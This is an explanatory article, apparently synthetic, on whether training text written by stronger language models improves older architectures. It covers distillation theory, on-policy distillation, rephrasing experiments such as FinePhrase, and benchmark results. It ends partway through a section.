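# Synthetic data from stronger language models and broad capability gains in older architectures

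## The claim and the terms it uses

In work on language models, synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote or rewrote. Developers mix it with text that people wrote. The model that produces the synthetic data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. If newer models are better largely because earlier models wrote better training text for them, then an older network design trained on that text should also improve at many kinds of task.

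OpenAI publicized a version of this idea when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In the launch broadcast (The Sun, *LIVE*, 2025), a researcher said the company had used o3, an earlier reasoning model, to write "a high-quality synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5. The blog post *Feel AGI yet* (2025) identifies him as Sébastien Bubeck. He said the curriculum taught complex topics in a way the raw web could not, and that the advance came more from the kind of data than from its quantity. He added that this interaction between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each model does more to prepare the training of the next.

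Bubeck gave no figure for what the curriculum contributed. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), lists scores such as 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but does not mention the curriculum. Neither the talk nor the post compares GPT-5 with a version trained without it. In the broadcast, OpenAI put o3 at 69.1% on the same test, but the 5.8-point gap could come from the curriculum or from anything else that changed between the two models. Bubeck's statement is good evidence that a leading developer trains on its own models' text, but it does not show how much this helps, and the self-improvement loop was a forecast.

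Bubeck also did not mention older architectures. That part of the claim comes from a broader argument about data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly enlarged their models and datasets and improved the data, while architectures and core training methods stayed essentially the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient, which seems far too much for two fairly similar designs. The article offers two explanations, which are that data has improved, partly through synthetic data, and that a few design changes help more as training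 runs grow.

### How training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

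Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. In symbols,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it),

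where N is the number of tokens predicted. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the power L. A loss of 3.29 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 27 equally likely tokens.

Researchers compute loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. The largest developers still use this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large corpus and argues that progress on this one process is the key to understanding advances in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models, all measured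 on the same held-out data from the company's codebase. On that data, the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This trend combines the effects of more computation, better architectures and better text, including synthetic text, so it does not show how much of the acceleration is due to the text.

Post-training follows pretraining and usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a typical version, used for a model built primarily for Tamil. The training program computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users will type. A teacher, in most cases the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, wrote the replies in the generated part of the data. In reinforcement learning,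 the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, and pretraining loss does not depend on it.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that show how much the later stages can add. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anyone who credits a new model's abilities to synthetic text therefore has to rule out reinforcement learning as the source. In Raschka's account, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it, which makes it harder to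 interpret a student's improvement after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The student may have acquired a new ability, or the answers may have brought out one it already had, which is called elicitation.

Abilities, unlike loss, are measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are closer to the training text than their names suggest. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models pretrained on different corpora scored higher when the word frequencies of the corpus were closer to those of the benchmark. Developers can easily produce synthetic text in any form they like, including questions and answers that look like a test, so it could raise scores partly because it resembles the benchmark.

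### What can be old about an architecture

Everyday talk of "a better model" does not distinguish between four parts of a trained model: the architecture, the recipe, the data and the trained weights. The architecture is the structure of the network. Most current language models are transformers, which relate each token directly to the tokens before it. The recipe is the architecture together with the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the initialization and the training schedule. Running the recipe on the data produces the trained weights. The release that accompanied *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) includes the weights, the full training data, the code and recipes, and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore change one part while holding the others fixed, which they cannot do when a developer publishes only the finished model.

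"Older architecture" can therefore mean several things. One is an early transformer design that researchers train again from random weights on newer data. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) is a recent example. Its target was the result of llm.c, an earlier reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, which has around 124 million weights. After training on 9.89 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, llm.c reached a held-out loss near 3.29 and a score near 0.299 on HellaSwag, a four-way multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 0.25.

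The phrase "older architectures" can also mean older, already trained models that a developer now fine-tunes. Their weights still hold what they learned from their original data. If they improve, the gain is partly due to that earlier pretraining, and fine-tuning may have elicited abilities they already had. Such an experiment can show that old models are capable of more than they had previously shown, but it provides little evidence about the old architecture itself.

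The phrase can also refer to a different kind of network. Before transformers, the standard choice for text was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward. An LSTM's structure may limit what the student can learn. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure computation) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Better text would have to make up for a gap that grows with compute, at least over the small range in those experiments.

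### Five premises

The claim that text from stronger models gives older architectures broad jumps in capability combines five premises, any of which could be false while the others hold.

1. Text can carry ability. In the usual arrangement the student never receives the teacher's weights, and often not even its full probabilities over next tokens. Whatever the teacher can do has to leave enough of a mark in its writing for another network to pick up.

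2. The teacher's strength is what helps. Model-written text might also help because it is cleaner than web pages, because it presents the same facts in several formats, or because there is simply more of it. In the experiments of *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) the paraphrasing model was SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which is tiny beside a frontier model. If a teacher of that size supplies most of the benefit, the special abilities of o3 or its successors explain little of it.

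3. The gain is broad, meaning that it reaches kinds of task which the synthetic text neither covers nor imitates in format.

4. The gain survives a change of architecture. A newer network might be able to use text that an older one cannot, because of its memory, its capacity or merely its stability in long training runs.

5. The gain is large. Researchers often express size as a compute multiplier, the number of times more computation the baseline needs to match a result. For scale, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts the multiplier of a 2025 web corpus over a 2019 one at 12.0, for training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those corpora are filtered web text, so the number is a yardstick for synthetic data and not a measurement of it.

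Bubeck's remarks touch the first two premises and hint at the last. Breadth and independence from architecture need evidence from elsewhere.

### The ideal test

An experiment could settle the matter by training at least four models from random weights on the same natural text and giving the synthetic text to only two of them.

| | Natural text only | Natural and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Older architecture | A | B |
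| Newer architecture | C | D |

Each letter stands for a score on unfamiliar tasks. The older architecture gains B − A from the synthetic text, and the newer one gains D − C. If the claim is right, B − A is large and not much smaller than D − C. If B − A is close to zero while D − C is large, the text helps only an architecture that can use it. C − A is the gain from the newer architecture without synthetic text. To test the premise about the teacher's strength, the experimenters would add versions of B and D in which a weaker teacher wrote the same amount of text from the same source documents.

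The models in the left-hand column need a fair substitute for the synthetic text they don't receive. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes two ways to make the comparison, though its synthetic data came from cellular automata (grids that evolve by local rules) and not from a language model. In an additive comparison, synthetic training is added to a full run on natural language, so the extra computation may account for part of any gain. In a compute-matched comparison, the total budget C is fixed, with a fraction α going to synthetic data and the remaining (1 − α)C to natural language. The baseline is α = 0. Only the matched comparison can show that synthetic text is a better use of that compute than more training on natural text. Even then, the result can depend on the supply of natural text. One of the study's configurations allows just 100 million tokens of it, and a baseline with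 so little text may do worse because it is trained repeatedly on the same data.

The compute a teacher model uses to generate data is separate from the compute used to train the student. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* leaves paraphrase generation out of its training budget because paraphrases can be generated outside the training loop. This is reasonable for finding the best student for a given training run, but it overstates the benefit of synthetic data when measuring how efficient the whole process has become.

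Old designs also need careful tuning. A badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) will make an outdated network seem unable to benefit from good text. The differences between architectures can vary with scale, so experimenters should repeat the grid at several compute budgets.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closest to this design. The study crossed seven recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven corpora from the same years, and trained a model for every combination at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Because the training data differed, the models could not be ranked by loss on one fixed dataset, so the study compared their scores on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. Better web text mostly helped old and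 new recipes alike, which gives some support to the premise about architecture. But each combination was trained only once, the tests are familiar ones, and the paper states that it did not investigate synthetic data.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tests synthetic data but not older architectures. It adds up to 16 model-written paraphrases per document to the training data of students with 14 million to 600 million parameters, all of which use the recent OLMo 3 architecture.

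## How one model's text can raise another model's ability

Ordinary training on text written by a teacher model can pass an ability to a student model, because lowering the student's loss on that text amounts to making it more like the teacher.

### Why samples pull the student towards the teacher

Take one position in a text. Let q(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v there, and p(v) the probability that the student gives it. The teacher writes by drawing a token at random according to q, and the student's loss on that token is −ln p(v). Averaged over everything the teacher might have written, the expected loss is

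−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v) + Σ q(v) ln [q(v)/p(v)].

The first sum on the right is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its writing is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is never negative and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by shrinking the divergence.

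Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the student gives each 0.5. The student's expected loss is 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), of which 0.611 is the teacher's entropy and 0.082 is the divergence. Training can remove only the divergence, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would still have a loss of 0.611. A low loss on synthetic text may therefore only mean that the teacher's writing is predictable.

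The student trains on the teacher's text without seeing the probability of 0.7, but about seven texts in ten contain A. When the text contains A, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw score for A is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which pushes the score up. When the text contains B, the gradient is +0.5. The average is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, the same as if the student had trained on the teacher's probabilities directly, although training on samples is noisier. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, give the same result for whole sentences, where the loss against the teacher's full distribution over sentences is the average loss on sentences sampled from the teacher.

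The identity holds for text that a developer samples from the teacher and uses without changing it. Training on this text moves the student towards the teacher's mistakes as much as towards its skills, and only in the kinds of context that the text contains. A small student may also lack the capacity to bring the divergence near zero.

### Plain text or full probabilities

Distillation is older than large language models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean treated a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They observed that people tend to identify this knowledge with the network's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move to a network of another form. They trained small networks on the full probabilities produced by large ones, because the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers show how a large network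 generalizes. For example, a network that recognizes a picture of a BMW will give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot".

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller one to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single output setting, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to recognize them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

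A single sampled token carries much less information than the teacher's full probabilities, so a student that gets only text needs more of it. Using the full probabilities requires access to the teacher's output layer and a vocabulary that both models share. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, in which the teacher and the student each assign probabilities to the same list of tokens at the same position. If the two models split words differently, their positions no longer line up. Text avoids this problem because the student splits it with its own tokenizer. The derivation also doesn't depend on the student's architecture, because it uses the student's probabilities and ignores how the network computes them. A transformer's output can therefore serve as training text for an LSTM, although the derivation does not show how much the LSTM can learn from it.

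Kim and Rush compared the two signals in machine translation. Their teacher was an LSTM with 221 million parameters, and one of their students had 84 million. In word-level distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each word of a human translation. In sequence-level distillation, it trained on the text of the teacher's own translations. They scored English-to-German output by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. When the student picked its most probable word at each step, it scored 14.7 without distillation. Word-level distillation added 0.7 points, and sequence-level distillation added 4.2, bringing the score to 18.9.

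Much of the 4.2-point gain came from the student concentrating its probability on fewer translations. When Kim and Rush had it search over five candidate translations instead, the gains were 0.1 and 1.4. The sequence-level student's perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7. A student can therefore get better at a task while its loss on human text gets much worse, so comparisons based on loss alone need care.

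Transfer between different kinds of network was already familiar by then. Kim and Rush cite a non-recurrent network that learned from a recurrent one, and a convolutional network that learned to mimic an LSTM in speech recognition. In translation, researchers came to do this routinely through text. Non-autoregressive translators produce all the words of a sentence in parallel, and *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) notes that almost all work on them used training sentences from an ordinary word-by-word translator to get competitive results. These systems are good evidence that text can pass an ability from one design to another, but because each did only one task, they provide no evidence that the ability is broad.

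### What the text can carry

Facts are the simplest thing for one model to teach another through text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by Kevin Lu of the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents that no pretrained model could have seen. Its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%. People at the company presumably wrote most of those documents, but the training loss doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A teacher model can pass on only the facts it has, and the student can learn false statements just as easily. Training on new text can also weaken old abilities. The same training cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%.

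Text can also present known material in a form from which a student model learns more. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the same large collection of chess games written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, which can be found by simply tracking the pieces. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out which moves could have led there. The reversed version was harder to predict, but models learned more structure from it by the paper's proposed measure. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets. This result counts slightly against the common idea that synthetic text helps because it is clearer, since models with enough compute learned more from the less convenient order.

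Showing intermediate steps is one way presentation can help a student model learn. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To answer 23 × 47 directly, it has to do the whole multiplication within that limit. If the text reads 23 × 40 = 920, 23 × 7 = 161, 920 + 161 = 1,081, each prediction is easier, and later ones can use the results already written. The student also gets a training signal on every step, rather than just a few digits to memorize.

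Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata made of a single row of binary cells, each updated from its own state and its two neighbors'. One of these, Rule 30, produces very irregular patterns. Models trained on 100 million tokens to predict the row 48 steps after a starting row made no progress. In a separate experiment with 8 steps, a transformer reached the lowest theoretically possible loss. Text that printed the row after every eighth step would replace one prediction the models failed to learn with six of a kind that a transformer can learn. This extrapolates from two different set-ups, but both use the same rule and differ in how much work the student must do between one piece of text and the next.

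Another experiment tested what happens when the text leaves out information. The model had to predict the result of four steps of Rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. The compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. But the model learned more structure with a few cells hidden than with none, because it had to reason about the missing cells. So a worked solution can leave some gaps, as long as they are small enough for the student model to fill.

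Text from a stronger model can also change a student model's style. A student may be able to solve a problem but still fail because it answers too briefly, skips the checking or misreads what kind of reply the user wants. Examples of careful work make careful replies more likely without adding knowledge, which is the simplest form of elicitation. But the student may learn only the style. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its factual accuracy.

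### Selection can add what the teacher lacks

A student trained on all of a teacher's output learns to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. Developers can do better by discarding some of that output. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one correct solution is about 94%. If a program can check the answers, the developer can keep the correct solutions and train the student only on those.

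The derivation above still applies, but q is now the distribution of the kept solutions, which are all correct. A student that matched q perfectly would be right on the first attempt at problems the teacher gets right three times in ten. The kept solutions diverge from the teacher's unfiltered ones by ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats per solution, and this information comes from the checker.

The arithmetic overstates the method's benefit in two ways. A 30% success rate may mean that the teacher always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case eight tries solve no more problems than one. Also, a checker that tests only the final answer keeps lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a teacher that guesses at random will pick the right answer at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, but its reasoning will be worthless.

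Kim and Rush used an early form of selection without a checker. They had the teacher produce 35 candidate translations of each sentence, kept the one closest to the human translation, and continued training the teacher on the selected translations. Its score rose from 17.7 to 19.6 when it picked the most probable word each time, but only from 19.5 to 19.8 when it searched over five candidates. Most of the gain again came from the teacher becoming more decisive, and the rest came from the human translations used to select the candidates.

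Filtering generated text works best in mathematics and code because a program can check them strictly. The formal mathematics tests in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) apply filtering when the model answers rather than in training. The model drafts solutions in ordinary language, discards those that fail its own review and uses the rest to guide formal proofs, which a strict verifier then checks. The model scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam competition. Developers have weaker filters for open-ended writing. Interconnects' *Frontiers in synthetic data*, a 2024 newsletter post, describes how Nvidia scored generated dialogues with a reward model (a model trained to predict which replies are better) and dropped those below a threshold. The post also suggests that filtering helps prevent the collapse that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own output. A reward model can make errors that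 a proof checker cannot, and the student then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

### The objection from information theory

One general argument is that text from one model should not be able to raise another's ability, because it contains no information that was not already in the teacher model and its prompts. Computers sample from language models using pseudorandom numbers, so the process is deterministic and cannot create information. In Shannon's theory, information is measured by entropy, the average surprise of a random outcome, and a function's output has no more entropy than its input. A similar limit applies to Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x. If a program f processes x, then K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a related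 result, that processing two strings separately cannot increase the information they share by more than roughly the length of the programs that process them.

The objection is correct about the teacher, but the student doesn't start with the teacher's information. If the teacher trained on data that the student never saw, its text can give the student new information, and no theorem rules this out. The objection has force when both models trained on the same data, or when a model trains on its own output.

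Even there it assumes a reader with unlimited time to compute. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone who has to find them still learns something from being told. Finzi and colleagues make the general point with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from only the rules and a training algorithm, both short to write down. By Kolmogorov's measure, its weights contain hardly any information beyond that short description. Yet they take up megabytes, and nobody could work out the strategy from the rules without doing the computation.

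Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity to measure how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within that computational limit. A separate measure, time-bounded entropy, covers what remains unpredictable to the learner. The area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, because a model that keeps improving for a long time is absorbing a lot of structure.

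The cellular automata show that extra computation does not always help. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps, using programs of almost the same length and the same amount of compute. Rule 15 produced simple periodic patterns, which the models learned quickly but gained little from. Rule 30's output looked random to the models, so they learned nothing. Rule 54 produced complicated, partly predictable patterns, and the loss kept falling slowly throughout training. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier theory, predictive V-information, which also concludes that processing cannot raise Shannon entropy but can bring out structure that a limited observer could not have reached before.

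Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend transformations that are hard to undo. By that standard, the solution to a hard problem is better than a light paraphrase, which is easy to turn back into the original. This is consistent with the idea that strong teachers write better training text, since they can do more work that the student could not repeat, but it doesn't prove it. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task, as Finzi and colleagues point out.

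### Letting the teacher grade the student's own work

A student model trained on a teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher reached, which is a weakness in long answers. If the student makes an early mistake, it can end up in a situation the training text doesn't cover, and its errors can compound. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own answers, but the only feedback is whether the final result was right.

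On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher only computes the probability it would have given each token. The score for a token is ln q − ln p. In the two-token example, the student scores ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 for writing A and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for writing B, and training makes A more likely. The average score is −0.087, which is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. Training on text reduces the divergence in the opposite direction. Tokens that the student never writes get no score, so on-policy distillation strengthens behavior that the student already shows occasionally, while training on text can introduce new behavior. Developers therefore often fine-tune on the teacher's text first.

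*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested an early form of on-policy distillation, which beat ordinary distillation on grade-school mathematics problems. Thinking Machines reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with another model's worked solutions brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and that about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% through more fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needs 9 to 30 times less compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate the teacher's text. The saving is approximate because the estimate extends a trend line.

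Thinking Machines improved Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the improved version as the teacher for the original. It trained the student on 5,120 graded attempts at a single calculus problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. One problem about limits cannot teach all the mathematics in a competition, so the student must already have had most of the ability that the training elicited.

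On-policy distillation became a standard way to assemble large models in 2026. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how a developer trains separate specialists in mathematics, code and other fields with reinforcement learning, then has all of them grade a single student. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, DeepSeek fine-tuned the student on text from six specialists for V3.2 in December 2025, then switched to on-policy distillation from more than ten for V4 in April 2026. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines twelve specialists, with each teacher supplying its probabilities over the full vocabulary.

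Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared on-policy distillation, in which teachers grade the student's own output, with fine-tuning on text the teachers wrote. The student had 30 billion parameters, and the teachers were specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale from the student's starting score (0) to the specialists' scores (1), on-policy distillation averaged 0.94 and fine-tuning averaged 0.82. Fine-tuning achieved all of the gain in instruction following but only 65% of it in software engineering, where a task can run to 50 turns and early mistakes can affect more of the later work. The gap may partly reflect how well each method was tuned, however. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher outputs matched the on-policy method.

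Ma and colleagues' comparison usefully measures how much text alone can do, but their teachers were closely related to the student, all coming from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. This is typical of current practice. Hugging Face remarks that teachers are usually the same size as the student and differ from it in specialization, and in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) every specialist shares the student's architecture and tokenizer. With Ma and colleagues' own mathematics specialist, the student's score on AIME 2026 rose from 54.5% to 65.3%. When they replaced that specialist with a much larger and stronger model from outside the lineage, the score instead fell from 54.5% to 51.6%.

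Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, attribute failures of this kind to the teacher and student favoring different next tokens in the same context, so the student can learn little from the teacher's grades. They fixed some failing pairs by first fine-tuning the student on text the teacher had written. An older architecture with its own vocabulary and no common ancestor would differ even more from its teacher, so training it on plain text is more practical.

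## Rewritten and generated text in pretraining

Developers can have a teacher model write new documents for pretraining or rewrite existing web pages, which researchers call rephrasing. In controlled rephrasing experiments, the format of the new text has mattered much more than the size of the teacher, once the teacher is above a modest size. For rephrased text, this is evidence against the premise that the gains come from the teacher's strength.

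### From textbooks to rewritten web pages

Microsoft's phi models made generated text well known as pretraining data. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced the first of them. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its co-authors, later described GPT-5's curriculum for OpenAI. Microsoft trained small models on textbook-style text from a larger model, on the theory that models learn more per token from clear explanations and exercises than from ordinary web pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues credit the phi series with pioneering this kind of pretraining text in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They add that the 2024 Phi-4 report claimed a particular benefit for reasoning but acknowledged risks of weak factual grounding and hallucination. The phi models scored well for their size, though later checks on new tests cast doubt on some of those scores.

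Kang and colleagues imitated the method with Mistral-7B, an open model. They gave the model a web page and had it outline a ten-chapter textbook, such as one on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. It then wrote each chapter for readers ranging from schoolchildren to experts. Because it wrote from the outline alone, without the web page, most of the detail had to come from what it had learned in training.

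Rephrasing keeps a page's content and changes its form. The same model turned a shop's page for a Porsche intercooler into an encyclopedia-style article and, with a different prompt, into a list of questions and answers. The list contained a small misreading, in which the page's statement that the part "bolts in stock location" became a question about where to install the bolts.

### Changing the format and changing the teacher

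Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied the prompt, the teacher and the source text separately. In the main experiments, they trained students with 1.2 billion parameters from random weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them web text and half a teacher's rewriting of web text. They then averaged the students' scores on 12 benchmarks. The six "architectural families" compared in the paper are families of teachers. All the students were transformers of one recent design, so the experiments did not test older architectures.

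The teacher was usually Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the source was usually FineWeb-HQ, the pages of a large web collection that a classifier had rated most educational. A student trained only on FineWeb-HQ scored 11.82. When the teacher paraphrased half of the text in the style of Wikipedia, the score rose to 13.14. Lists of frequently asked questions raised it to 14.45, tables with a question attached to 14.83, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions to 15.31. A prompt that asked for textbook-like passages restating the page's knowledge gave no gain, with a score of 11.81. DCLM, the best of the plain web collections and the paper's main baseline, scored 13.77.

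With the teacher fixed, the choice of prompt changed the score by 3.5 points. Niklaus and colleagues then kept the word-problem prompt and varied the size of the teacher, for students of four sizes.

| Teacher | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
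| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The smallest teacher was clearly worse. Above 1 billion parameters there was no consistent trend, and the largest teacher never gave the best result. Many of the remaining differences could be due to chance, because changing only the random seeds in a separate set of 72 runs gave standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49 points.

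Two teachers of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, differed more. Averaged over the four new formats, text from SmolLM2 gave 16.55 and text from Qwen 3 gave 14.49. SmolLM2's text was sloppier. When Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 math word problems from each teacher, 78.9% of Qwen 3's equations were correct but only 57.3% of SmolLM2's were. Almost a quarter of SmolLM2's "problems" contained no digits, such as one asking who the architect Paul Revere Williams was.

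Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's advantage mainly to variety. Of Qwen 3's 10,000 problems, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and Qwen 3 used only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. They also note that SmolLM2's fine-tuning had included rewriting exercises. The evidence for variety is a fairly weak correlation (−0.29 between rigid formatting and student performance), so variety may be only part of the explanation. Still, a teacher that was worse at arithmetic wrote the more useful training text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students benefit mainly from the teacher's problem-solving ability.

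Small teachers also use much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. They estimate that REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens from a teacher with 70 billion parameters, took about 352,000 GPU-hours.

### Which scores rose

The effect varied widely between tests. Compared with the DCLM baseline, the word-problem text raised the score on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, from 42.56 to 53.81. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 15.26 to 20.73. But the score fell from 9.25 to 7.68 on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and from 7.42 to 6.11 on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge. SQuAD accounts for more than half of the 1.54-point rise in the average.

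Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing "general pretraining data quality" with "benchmark-format alignment". Much of their synthetic text gives some information followed by a question about it and the answer, which is close to the SQuAD task. A student model could score higher on SQuAD because its reading comprehension has improved, or because it has trained on many more examples in that format.

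The losses on HellaSwag and PIQA may not be due to rewriting, because the DCLM student also had different web text. The right baseline for the effect of rewriting is the student trained only on FineWeb-HQ, which scored 7.51 on HellaSwag and 5.73 on PIQA. Adding word problems raised all twelve scores above that baseline, including those two slightly. The gain was fairly broad, although it was far larger on SQuAD than on any other benchmark.

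The same comparison makes the size of the gain less certain. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote DCLM pages as tutorials and mixed them with ordinary DCLM text, the student scored 13.69, no better than the 13.77 from DCLM alone, whereas the tutorial format had added about 2.5 points with FineWeb-HQ. They did not repeat the DCLM test with word problems or tables, which may have done better, but part of the benefit of rewriting clearly depends on how good the original web text was.

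Low-quality text has the most to gain from rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote the pages that the classifier had rated lowest as tutorials and used them to replace half of the FineWeb-HQ text. The score rose from 11.82 to 12.99, even though the student now saw less of the highly rated text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar result in German. Qwen3-8B rewrote about 84 billion tokens of low-rated web text, and students trained only on the rewritten version matched students trained on originals with better ratings. In such cases, rewriting can partly replace quality filtering while keeping pages that a filter would discard.

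*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports gains that are more even across tests. Students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters beat the baselines on 13, 12 and 13 of 14 tests, and averaged 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than students trained on the strongest competing synthetic dataset. This is evidence that well-made synthetic text can help on many familiar tests at once. But DatologyAI sells data and has not released this dataset. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of its prompts with a small teacher, neither beat DCLM.

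### Loss on text that people wrote

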